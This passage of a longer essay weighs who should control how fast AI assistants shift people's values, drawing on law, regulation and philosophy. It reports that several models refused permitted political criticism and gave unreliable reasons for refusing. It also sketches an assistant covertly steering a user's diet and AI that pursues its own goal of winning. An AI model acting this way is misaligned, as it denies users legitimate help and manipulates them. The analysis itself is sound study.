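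Congress could override state AI laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would keep state protections for minors, so SB 243 would probably survive, but states might not be able to require auditors to measure how assistants affect political opinion. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum and leaving stricter state laws in force, and her party takes over the House in January.

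### China's rules for humanlike services

China has gone furthest in regulating how people become attached to AI. It published draft rules in December 2025, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw as a significant expansion beyond content controls to address psychological harm. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that simulate a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains them article by article.

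Several of the rules are relevant to the pace of change. In the law firm's translation, providers may not engage in "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction", which is close to a legal ban on sycophancy. They also may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions. They must send a reminder to users who show signs of dependence after every two hours of continuous use, and must let users leave when they ask, without trying to prolong the conversation. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members, and can use other companion services only in a special mode with time limits.

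But the same article that bans excessive flattery also bans content that "violates socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that it rejects. Training data must also comply with socialist core values. China's rules therefore affect both how fast AI assistants change people's values and in what direction, and a company must meet both sets of demands in one safety assessment before launch.

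The effect on pace is narrower than it looks, because the rules exclude question-and-answer services, work assistants and educational tools, and most people use a general assistant for these purposes. The fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even where someone comes to harm. A large company would worry far more about the authorities' power to shut the service down.

### How a government could steer the answers

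Opponents of regulation fear seeing China's combination in other countries. To enforce a limit on how fast assistants change people's values, officials would have to see what assistants tell people, decide which answers count as influence, and be able to punish companies. Officials could use the same powers to protect a president from criticism. They may not even need to give an order, because a company that depends on their goodwill can guess which answers will cause trouble. Users would have no easy way to tell that criticism was missing, because an assistant's answers are private and, unlike copies of a censored newspaper, differ from one user to the next.

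State restrictions on speech already appear to affect AI assistants. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (July 2026) reported that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or China's leader. The story covered a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post.

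The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six developers with seven requests in March 2026. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two were for content that justified or joked about violence. The study named four targets in each of ten places and repeated every request five times, which produced 13,524 usable answers. Five of the places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or don't enforce them.

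The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The rates varied a lot by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in either group. When asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. When they did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, often because of the danger to protesters, which may be reasonable advice.

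The requests came from an Australian internet address and went mostly to servers in the United States, so no Thai or Saudi law applied to them. Some refusals cited such laws anyway. Others cited a general policy against criticising world leaders, although the same model had just written a flyer against Trump. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

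The study can't show that any government asked for this. The Board couldn't tell whether the cause was training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. Taiwan strongly protects speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries, which counts against a simple explanation. The researchers also tested only in English, and on the underlying models rather than the apps people use. Developers have since replaced several of those models.

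State influence can also come through the text that models learn from. According to the Associated Press, American university researchers asked chatbots the same questions in different languages for a study published in *Nature* in May 2026. In English, ChatGPT answered that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try. If a state can shape an assistant's answers abroad by controlling what people publish at home, leaving assistants unregulated doesn't prevent government influence over them.

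### The American order against ideological bias

The United States has tried to influence models more openly. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

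The order formally covers only what the government buys, but a developer that sells one model to everyone might change that model to keep a federal contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political neutrality within four months of the order. Nobody has shown that the order caused them to do so, and both companies had worked on the problem before.

The idea then spread from procurement to consumer protection. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. It said companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving customers (FTC, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reads this as covering any steering towards goals that users did not request and would not reasonably expect. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but only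 if the disclosure was prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect.

Much of this resembles what critics of covert influence want. The FTC's theory would cover a company that secretly told its assistant to promote a basic income, while the European ban probably wouldn't. But the FTC's own example is a company that trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". The agency also singled out Colorado's law on AI discrimination, saying it coerced companies into serving the state's ideology, though Colorado had already replaced that law with a weaker one in May.

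Critics raised several objections to the FTC's proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't identify one false advertisement or one deceived consumer. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the FTC's speculative worry with the Oversight Board's measured results.

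### What free-speech law allows

American courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects what an AI assistant writes. A model has no constitutional rights, but its developer may, because choosing how a model answers resembles editing, and users have a right to receive information. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech and that protecting it is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give. At a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of EPIC called government control over viewpoints probably the largest danger, but rejected the idea that everything about a chatbot counts as speech.

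If a court treats the output as speech, a rule on its content survives only if the government proves that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Few rules pass that test. A content-neutral rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts are often even more lenient when a law requires companies to disclose plain facts, such as that the user is talking to a machine.

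This creates a problem for anyone who wants to slow changes in values specifically. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a rule that singles out a subject is content-based even if it treats every opinion on that subject alike. A cap on how often assistants bring up politics would therefore face the strictest test, even though it would favour no party. Limits on the length of all conversations would face an easier test, but they would also interrupt people doing unrelated tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

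The Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection in 2011. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it treated a platform's selection of posts as expression, although Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether that still holds when a company lets an AI make the selection. The Court upheld the fairness doctrine for broadcasters in *Red Lion* (1969), but it relied on the scarcity of radio frequencies, which doesn't limit chatbots.

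Lower courts have been less protective of technology companies. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose denied motions from several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes that ruling for protecting blocking speech but not recommending it. If other courts follow, legislators would have more freedom to regulate what an assistant volunteers than what it refuses to write. The First Amendment question is also open in a suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company from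 the suit.

European law protects a similar right but allows wider exceptions. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but it allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as protecting health or the rights of others. Judges assess whether each restriction is proportionate, and the European Court of Human Rights has even upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television. A European legislature would therefore have more room to regulate how fast AI assistants change the way people form values, but a European government would also have more room to use such a rule to protect itself.

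Courts in Europe have also begun to hold developers responsible for what their chatbots write. In September 2025 the Regional Court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact's funding, and treated the claim as xAI's own statement. If companies are legally responsible for what their chatbots write, they may find it easier to claim a right to publish it.

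### Whether neutral rules and independent regulators prevent abuse

Supporters of regulation reply that a government can limit its own ability to misuse it. It can give enforcement to a regulator whose members can't be dismissed by ministers, restrict that regulator to content-neutral rules, and let courts review its decisions.

The FTC's record is a hard test of that reply. Congress designed the FTC as a bipartisan commission of five members with fixed terms. President Trump removed its two Democrats in March 2025, and the vote on the AI statement was 2 to 0. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. The proposal's wording is fairly neutral, since it forbids secret steering in any ideological direction, but an agency can still enforce such a rule against one ideology and ignore another.

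Courts have restrained the FTC only in part. According to Techdirt, a federal court found in May 2026 that the agency's investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment, and the FTC sued the nonprofit a month later. An organisation that wins the first case still has to pay lawyers for the second, and an AI company that sees this may decide that making its assistant more cautious would cost less than a legal fight.

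Yet the same record weakens the case for having no rules. The FTC's proposal relies on an old law against deceptive trade, so it needed no new AI statute. Officials can also pressure companies informally. Techdirt reported in April 2026 on a ruling that Pam Bondi, the former attorney general, had violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms remove speech. Governments already have ways to steer assistants, and a narrow statute might at least give a company grounds to object when an official asks for more than the statute allows.

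Neutral rules also differ in how much discretion they give officials. If a law requires companies to publish certain figures, a court can easily check whether they did. The Oversight Board wants developers to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped a reply. Officials would find these disclosure rules hard to abuse, because the rules expose their own conduct. Requiring approval before launch is much riskier, because an official can delay a product for months without giving the real reason.

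The rules that are hardest for governments to abuse also do the least to slow changes in how people form values. Requiring disclosure does little to change how many people use assistants, how much they use them, or how much each conversation affects them. To make an assistant less persuasive, a regulator would have to examine what it says and how well it persuades people, and that is the power opponents least want officials to have.

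### Foreign and open-weight models

A rule on pace also has to reach the assistants people use, which is fairly easy for large commercial services, even across borders. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their systems in Europe, and regulators can put pressure on intermediaries such as app stores. China requires app stores to check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments, although the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the rules themselves are unlikely to reach providers abroad. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores.

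Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models. The AI Act exempts much open-source AI, but not systems that fall under its ban on manipulation, so the ban legally covers an altered model running on a campaign group's own server. To enforce it, a regulator would first have to learn that the server existed. The original developer can't help, because it can't see or withdraw a copy that someone else is running.

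This gap may matter less for ordinary use, because pace is an average over a population. Suppose a rule halved the effect of each conversation on regulated assistants, and 5% of conversations were on unregulated ones. The average effect would still fall by 47.5%. If the rule annoyed people so much that a fifth of all conversations moved to unregulated assistants, the average effect would fall by 40%. A regulator that wanted to slow a broad social change could probably accept that much unregulated use, though one that wanted to prevent a single catastrophic use of AI could not.

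Open weights also limit governments' control over the direction in which assistants shift people's values. A model keeps its trained behavior wherever it runs. In the Oversight Board's tests, a DeepSeek model hosted by an American cloud company refused to write a flyer against the Saudi government, citing Saudi law. But anyone with the weights can retrain them, and in February 2025 Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

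Covert campaigns are a harder problem. Velez and colleagues needed only written instructions to make DeepSeek V3.2 argue for a policy, and their participants knew they were in a study. A political group could build a free budgeting or recipe assistant with the same model and give it similar instructions. Users would see an ordinary app, only the group would have a record of their conversations, and an audit of OpenAI or Google would not find it.

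## The case for letting each person decide

A company or government that controls how fast assistants change people's values sets one pace for everybody. But a widower who is rethinking his religion may want to talk it over with Claude every night, while his neighbour only wants help with spreadsheets. Supporters of individual choice see no reason to overrule either of them. They don't think any pace is correct for a whole population, and they see its overall pace as just the combined result of its members' choices.

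### Mill's argument for choosing your own life

Mill held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good is not a good enough reason, because "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Other people may still reason or plead with him, so an assistant may argue with its user. But Mill extended this freedom to dealings with others only where they give "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", which would leave covert persuasion unprotected.

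Mill gives his reasons in the third chapter of *On Liberty*. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it, and even sound advice may not suit the person who gets it. Someone who follows a custom just because it is the custom also gets no practice in choosing, and he thought moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He wanted people to try "different experiments of living" so that everyone could see how they turned out.

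This argument counts against a regulator who would slow everyone down, and also against an assistant that makes its user's choices. Mill imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the people of his day for them. So a person who takes all of an assistant's advice is within their rights, but has given up much of what Mill thought the right to choose was for.

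### A test for legitimate change

Mill's principle gives no way to distinguish a person's own change of mind from one that somebody else engineered. In a sequence of essays that includes *Premise one* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that values are malleable, and that a change in them can be legitimate or illegitimate depending on how it came about. She looks at the process because the result is hard to judge fairly. Someone who has given up meat will probably approve of the change, while their earlier self might not have. Her test is how far the person directed the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

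Ammann's examples are about jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, goes to concerts for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches video after video that a recommendation algorithm has picked, and becomes obsessed. She considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, and places Finley's somewhere between them.

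Suppose Ruth eats meat most days, and in January she asks an assistant for cheap recipes. A lentil dish gets her wondering how farmers raise chickens. In February she asks for the best arguments for and against eating meat, and in March she talks to a cousin who keeps sheep. She gives up meat for two weeks in April, goes back to it, and stops for good in June. This change looks legitimate because Ruth raised the question herself, heard the other side, and could turn back, as she did in April.

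In another version of Ruth's case, the dates and the outcome are the same but the assistant behaves differently. It has stored Ruth's remark that a slaughterhouse video upset her, and it mentions the video whenever she asks about dinner. It offers meatless recipes unless she insists on meat, and praises her each time she skips it. The assistant never lies, and Ruth could close the app. But she didn't set out to reconsider meat, and she can't redirect a process she hasn't noticed. This version is close to Finley's case. If the company planned all this to sell her a vegetarian meal kit, it moves towards Elsa's.

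An assistant could also hold Ruth back. If its memory lists steak as her favourite food and it answers every doubt with a better steak recipe, she may never think those doubts through. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in values or prevent legitimate ones.

The test is too strict for some cases. If Ruth asks a friend to lock her freezer for a month, she can't easily change course, but few people would call the result illegitimate. Ammann accepts that her test rules out some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button, with no way to back out. People who want AI to hasten moral progress may find that too great a loss, but she thinks giving up the test risks something much worse.

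It is also hard to apply from outside. Ruth ends up a contented vegetarian in both versions, so a survey would record the same answer. Ruth knows better than anyone how she got there, except in the version where the assistant steered her. A test based on her own account is therefore only as reliable as her ability to notice influence.

### How simple values crowd out rich ones

People can also lose values that nobody is trying to change. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a device or an institution offers a simplified version of something a person cares about, and "the simplified version takes over", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Two friends of a relative of his skipped the opera on a European holiday because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners to meet their Fitbit targets. He doubts they ever decided that steps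 mattered more than art or friendship.

Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for the way very explicit values narrow people's attention. Someone who cares about health in a loose way may notice their sleep, mood and sore knees. Once they have a step target, they mostly watch their step count. They are then less likely to notice what the target leaves out, and so less likely to discover that it was the wrong target.

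An assistant could cause this because personal advice requires some record of what the user cares about, and the record is usually short. Suppose Ruth feels vaguely uneasy about animals and the climate, and the assistant records this as a wish to cut the carbon footprint of her food. It starts estimating the emissions from each meal, and chicken's are far lower than beef's, so she switches to chicken and feels that she has acted on her conscience. But it takes well over a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. If the suffering of animals was most of what bothered her, she has made things worse by her own standards, and the emissions estimates won't show it.

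This is a conjecture, since the research Nguyen draws on is about rankings and other metrics, which have to be rigid so that large institutions can compare people. An assistant has less need for rigidity. It could record Ruth's unease in her own words and ask her about it again in a month.

Nguyen argues that value capture can harm people even when they choose it, which is a problem for the view that consent is enough. People often do choose it, as when they buy a Fitbit because the score will motivate them. He compares this to accepting a software licence, which people must take or leave as a whole. The harm, he argues, is that a ready-made value fits badly because the person hasn't adjusted it to their own life. A regulator would know even less about what fits Ruth, so Nguyen's argument doesn't justify letting a regulator decide for her. But it does mean that she needs to keep revising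 the details after she agrees at sign-up.

### Advisers that apply your values and advisers that question them

Some philosophers want AI systems built specifically to help people live by their own values. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, imagine Flora, who has to order lunch after her friends have argued about meat. An AI adviser that had learned her values from a questionnaire or her past choices could tell her which dish best fits those values. When she visits her grandmother, who has cooked her a chicken, it could remind her that she has regretted ignoring a cook's feelings in the past.

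Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, object to advisers that mostly tell people what to do. A friend can tell you that it is raining, or point at the window so that you see for yourself. If Flora only takes the adviser's word, she may eat the right lunch without understanding why it was right, and she will be no better at choosing if the service closes. They also fear "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skills through disuse. Their evidence is partly an analogy with navigation apps, which seem to weaken people's sense of direction. The analogy is suggestive, but conscience may not work the same way.

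Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed. It would supply evidence, ask Flora what she means by a word and point out where two of her claims conflict, then leave the decision to her. They admit that this is tiring and that people can be infuriated when their inconsistencies are pointed out, so a company that competes for users' approval has an obvious reason to sell the other kind of assistant.

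An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. If it asks meat-eaters to justify eating meat but asks vegetarians only whether they need a recipe, it favors vegetarianism without recommending it.

### People who want values they do not yet have

Benjamin Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks personalized advisers can work if they reason with their users. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), he describes an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who they are now and one of who they want to become. The adviser gives advice meant to narrow the gap between the two.

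Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a host has offered her. The adviser tells her that she wants to be a strict vegetarian, and she says that isn't who she is. The adviser may have misread her from the start, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value and be making an excuse. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that holds her to her old values may block a real change, but one that accepts whatever she says at dinner will go along with every lapse.

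It is harder still with people who aspire to a value they don't yet hold. Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that such people act on reasons they can't yet fully grasp. A beginner may sit through difficult music because she suspects there is something in it, but be unable to say much about why. A weak explanation may therefore indicate either an excuse or the early stage of a real change. A person's declared value isn't always the better guide, either. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong.

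Lang proposes what he calls co-reasoning. The adviser asks the user what she used to believe, what she felt when she read its advice and what has changed since. It normally supports the values she has endorsed on reflection, but she can challenge them. It asks for more justification when a change is large, sudden and poorly explained. It can't stop her eating the meat, but it won't revise its picture of her values until she gives reasons.

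An assistant that anchors its advice to a user's past preferences slows changes in her values, and someone has to decide by how much. A user whose conversion was sudden but sincere would keep getting advice based on her old values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found in simulations that stronger anchoring to past preferences left the population worse off, although faster updating might offset part of the loss.

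If nothing slows it down, the adviser might treat its own influence as the user's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that a chat of ten minutes or less shifted people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with AI material they couldn't interact with. The shift had receded by the next task. An adviser that asked about values at the end of a chat could therefore record a temporary shift as a lasting value, so it would do better to ask beforehand or some days later.

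Lang would also let users choose how strongly their adviser influences them, with a cautious setting for anyone who has no preference. This comes closest of all these proposals to letting each person set the pace.

### Freedom of thought as a legal right

International law already protects freedom of thought. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, lets states restrict how people act on their beliefs but not what they think. The legal scholar Nita Farahany argued in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) for a broader right to "cognitive liberty", meaning self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. She wrote mainly about devices that read or alter brain activity, but a chatbot that learns someone's doubts and answers them raises some of the same concerns.

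Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested in 2021 that freedom of thought includes the right to keep your thoughts private, not to be punished for them, and to be protected from impermissible attempts to alter them. He also said states should support conditions in which people can think freely. For assistants, privacy would mean that a company could not use Ruth's questions to infer that she was losing her faith and then sell that inference. Protection from alteration would rule out covert persuasion, and would probably require companies to show users what an assistant has stored about them. The right would also stop a government from forbidding Ruth to ask an assistant to argue her out of her religion.

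It is hard to decide which attempts to alter thought are impermissible. Courts can't balance an absolute right against other interests, so a broad definition would prohibit advertisements and sermons. A definition limited to brainwashing would allow flattery. Human rights treaties also bind states rather than companies, so OpenAI would have to respect the right only if a legislature or court applied it to private firms.

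### What users can control

Users already have some control over how assistants influence them, though most of the settings were designed for convenience.

| Control | What users can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Switch it off, delete stored details or use a temporary chat in ChatGPT | Users may not know which detail shaped an answer |
| Personalization | Write standing instructions, which ChatGPT has offered since 2023, or pick a preset personality | These settings mostly govern tone and format |
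| Opposing views | Ask for them in any assistant, or request them in standing instructions | Users have to think of it |
| Refusing moral advice | Tell the assistant not to give any | The assistant has to recognise a moral question, and may slip in a long chat |
| Choice of model | Switch to a rival, or run an open-weight model at home | A company can retire a model, and a user's history may not transfer |
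| Strength of influence | Ask for less advice; Lang proposes a proper setting | It is not a standard feature |

AI assistants already offer Socratic questioning, but mainly for coursework. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic introduced learning modes that guide students with questions before giving them answers. A similar mode for moral decisions would need little new technology.

Users can refuse moral advice, which reduces their exposure, or ask for opposing views, which may weaken the effect of each conversation. But if few people use these controls, the total influence barely changes. If 5% of users chose a setting that halved an assistant's influence on them, the average influence would fall by 2.5%. Someone who thinks the total doesn't matter could accept this if the other 95% had chosen their setting, but many of them will never have opened the menu.

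Companies could fix part of this by asking every new user to choose, with no option selected in advance. But they might not want to, and users can't add the setting to ChatGPT if it doesn't exist. Individual control therefore depends on companies offering it or a law requiring them to. Such a law could be content-neutral and would give officials little power over what assistants say.

### What one person's choice cannot protect

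If Ruth switches off every kind of personalization, she will still live among people who haven't. Assistants may have helped write her son's lessons, her priest's sermon and her councillor's speeches. She can't keep a local newspaper open by being its only subscriber, or keep arguing things out with neighbours who would rather ask ChatGPT. Landes and colleagues cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because a community corrects its mistakes only if enough of its members are thinking. On her account, people who defer to an authority are free-riding on those who don't.

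Mill's principle partly answers this, because it also protects the freedom to form groups. A congregation can ask its priest to write his own sermons, and parents can choose a school that teaches ethics without chatbots. Such groups can protect a way of life without imposing it on outsiders. Mill also feared a majority that enforces its own customs, and a general power to protect "our culture" from assistants could easily be used against dissenters.

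This argument is convincing where people disagree about which values to keep. It works less well where nearly everyone wants the same thing but nobody can secure it alone. If most residents of a town want the local newspaper to survive, but each gets the news from an assistant because it's quicker, the newspaper will close. Preventing that takes a binding agreement, such as a local tax to fund reporting, which individual settings can't replace.

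### Children and people who depend on an assistant

Mill limited his principle to adults, so age limits and parental controls don't contradict it, but the exception is a large one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research that teenagers are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers. It also cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that early conditions shape people's core values and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. If he is right, much of the long-run pace of change depends on young people, and parents, schools and legislators will have to set that pace for them.

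Dependent adults are a harder case, because they have the right to choose but may no longer be exercising much judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Some users asked for the wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later regretted messages that an assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

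Most people in that position don't complain. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that someone who has gradually handed over their judgement may be entirely satisfied, so their consent is not evidence of autonomy. Sharma and colleagues are more cautious, because they mostly measured the potential for harm, and they allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Many people let a priest or a spouse make some of their decisions, and few would propose to stop them.

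A defender of individual choice can reply that a rule strict enough for the most vulnerable users would treat everyone else as incompetent. It may be better to let people set limits on themselves in advance. Online gamblers in Britain can ban themselves from every licensed site for at least six months, and they can't cancel the ban during that time. An assistant could let a user set a similar limit on advice about her marriage, with a delay before she could lift it. That would protect people who foresee the danger, but somebody who already trusts the assistant more than herself is unlikely to set such a limit.

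## Whether moral change should be slowed down or sped up

People who argue over who should control the pace of moral change often disagree first about whether slower is better. For example, a country might come to reject factory farming in thirty years if its people argued only among themselves, but in five with the help of AI assistants. Someone who thinks factory farming is a grave wrong would blame the needless suffering of the extra twenty-five years on whoever slowed the assistants down, while someone who suspects that the assistants merely talk people into rejecting it would value those years as time to think.

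### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, argued in 2021 that it matters what drives a change in values. He contrasted deliberation with competition, in which he included making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. In his view, people who deliberate tend to become who they want to be and adopt views they really believe, while competition forces them to become good at winning, so they take up whichever ideology spreads best and delegate to whichever AI is available first.

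Christiano thought people should decide when and how AI enters their moral thinking, rather than deploying it to keep up with competitors and accepting whatever that does to their values. A newspaper editor might want a year to think before she lets an assistant draft opinion columns, but if a rival paper has already started, she may feel she has only a month. Her readers' views then change at a pace that neither she nor they chose.

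Christiano proposed "decoupling", in which two rivals, Alice and Bob, go on competing but keep the competition from affecting their conclusions about what they want. The more obvious remedy is to pause the competition until they have worked that out, but they would also have to halt any economic growth that could give one of them an advantage later, which is a lot to ask. People can already decouple a little by competing now and reflecting later, although years of competing will have changed them by then.

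Aligned AI, which reliably does what its users intend, might make decoupling much easier. Alice could spend ten years on a question without falling behind, because her AI would earn money and protect her while she thought. Once she knew what she wanted, she would tell it how to use what it had gained. Misaligned AI would make decoupling harder, because the best way to compete might be to build systems whose own goal is to win, and people would end up serving those systems' goals.

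Christiano admitted that persuasion complicates the plan. Alice needs to talk to Bob because he knows things she doesn't, and because people who think alone for too long can lose perspective. But Bob can also be selective in what he tells her or play on her fears, which gives each of them a reason to get a smarter AI before the other does. If Alice's AI protects her from manipulation, it has to decide which of Bob's arguments she hears.

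Christiano suggested that Alice and Bob might deliberate apart for a while, or agree early on what they won't do to each other. But people who separate stop learning from each other and may not trust each other when they meet again. Limits on persuasion hurt whoever is best at it or can afford the most advertising, so he expected those people to resist. Deliberating slowly is also risky, because Alice and Bob will find it easiest to promise each other fair treatment while neither knows who will end up stronger. If they talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them may be far ahead before they agree on anything.

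### Whether competition keeps thinking honest

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose comments inspired much of what Christiano wrote about persuasion, doubted that people would think well without competition. He suggested that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them conquered others, or because other societies copied them to avoid conquest or to match their standard of living. He feared that standards would drift without that pressure, because people partly choose beliefs as they choose clothes, to show which group they belong to, and fashions in belief can change in any direction. He also asked what would happen to public argument if AI did the competing, since people often argue to show off their intelligence or loyalty.

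Christiano had already conceded part of this. He imagined a community whose bad habits of thought lead it to absurd conclusions about what to do with its resources. Today it would lose ground to communities with more accurate views, but if competition no longer affected it, everyone else could only wait for it to "snap out of it". He hoped people could keep some of the discipline that competition imposes by competing in safer ways, such as states trying to be the best place to live.

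But he didn't accept that permanent decline was likely, and saw little evidence for it. He conceded that communist China might have changed course only because it was failing to meet basic material needs, which would support Dai's view. But he thought many such declines depended on violence and insecure property, both of which a well-designed decoupling would remove. Dai admitted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but pointed to what he saw as severe decline already under way. His examples included acquaintances who had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen and whom he could not persuade otherwise.

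Dai thought that bad deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that failures the wisest living people could avoid would destroy about 10%, and harder failures another 10%. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would leave most of the second, so on his figures, giving up competition would lose roughly 5% of the total. Neither man derived these guesses about the very long run from data. Christiano still considered the value lost to bad deliberation about as important a problem as AI alignment, but one that received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment.

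Christiano worried most that somebody would adopt a bad idea and then use AI to make it permanent, so he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. His concern was more about reversibility than speed, and it suggests a more selective policy than slowing all moral change. A person who changes their mind about eating meat in a week can change it back, whereas having an AI enforce their will on their grandchildren would settle the matter for people who never got to think about it.

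### Giving communities time to absorb change

Conservatives have a simpler reason to go slowly. Brad Littlejohn, a scholar of Christian ethics, wrote in WORLD Opinion's *Let's put AI on pause* (2023) that conservatives care about "the pace of change, every bit as much as its direction". Wise leaders of a church or school, he argued, introduce even urgently needed changes gradually, so people have time to adapt and learn. With technology, modern societies tend to innovate as fast as they can and fix the problems afterwards.

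Littlejohn supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and moral advice was only part of his concern. But his argument may suit moral change better than engineering. A family that has always cared for its old people at home relies on many unwritten habits, such as who visits on which day and who can't be left alone with whom. If assistants persuade most of the daughters in a town within a year that their careers should come first, the old people may need care before anyone has built a care home. If the change takes twenty years, the sons may have time to learn the work. Slow change also gives neighbouring towns a chance to watch and decide whether to copy it.

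The argument's weakness is that the people who need time to adapt are often not the people who suffer during the delay. Martin Luther King Jr. made this complaint in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail about white moderates who agreed with his aims but kept telling Black Americans to wait. The daughters in the example might say the same. The case for delay is therefore much stronger when a change would mostly burden the people asking for delay, or when nobody can yet tell whether the change is an improvement.

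### The claim that morality lags behind technology

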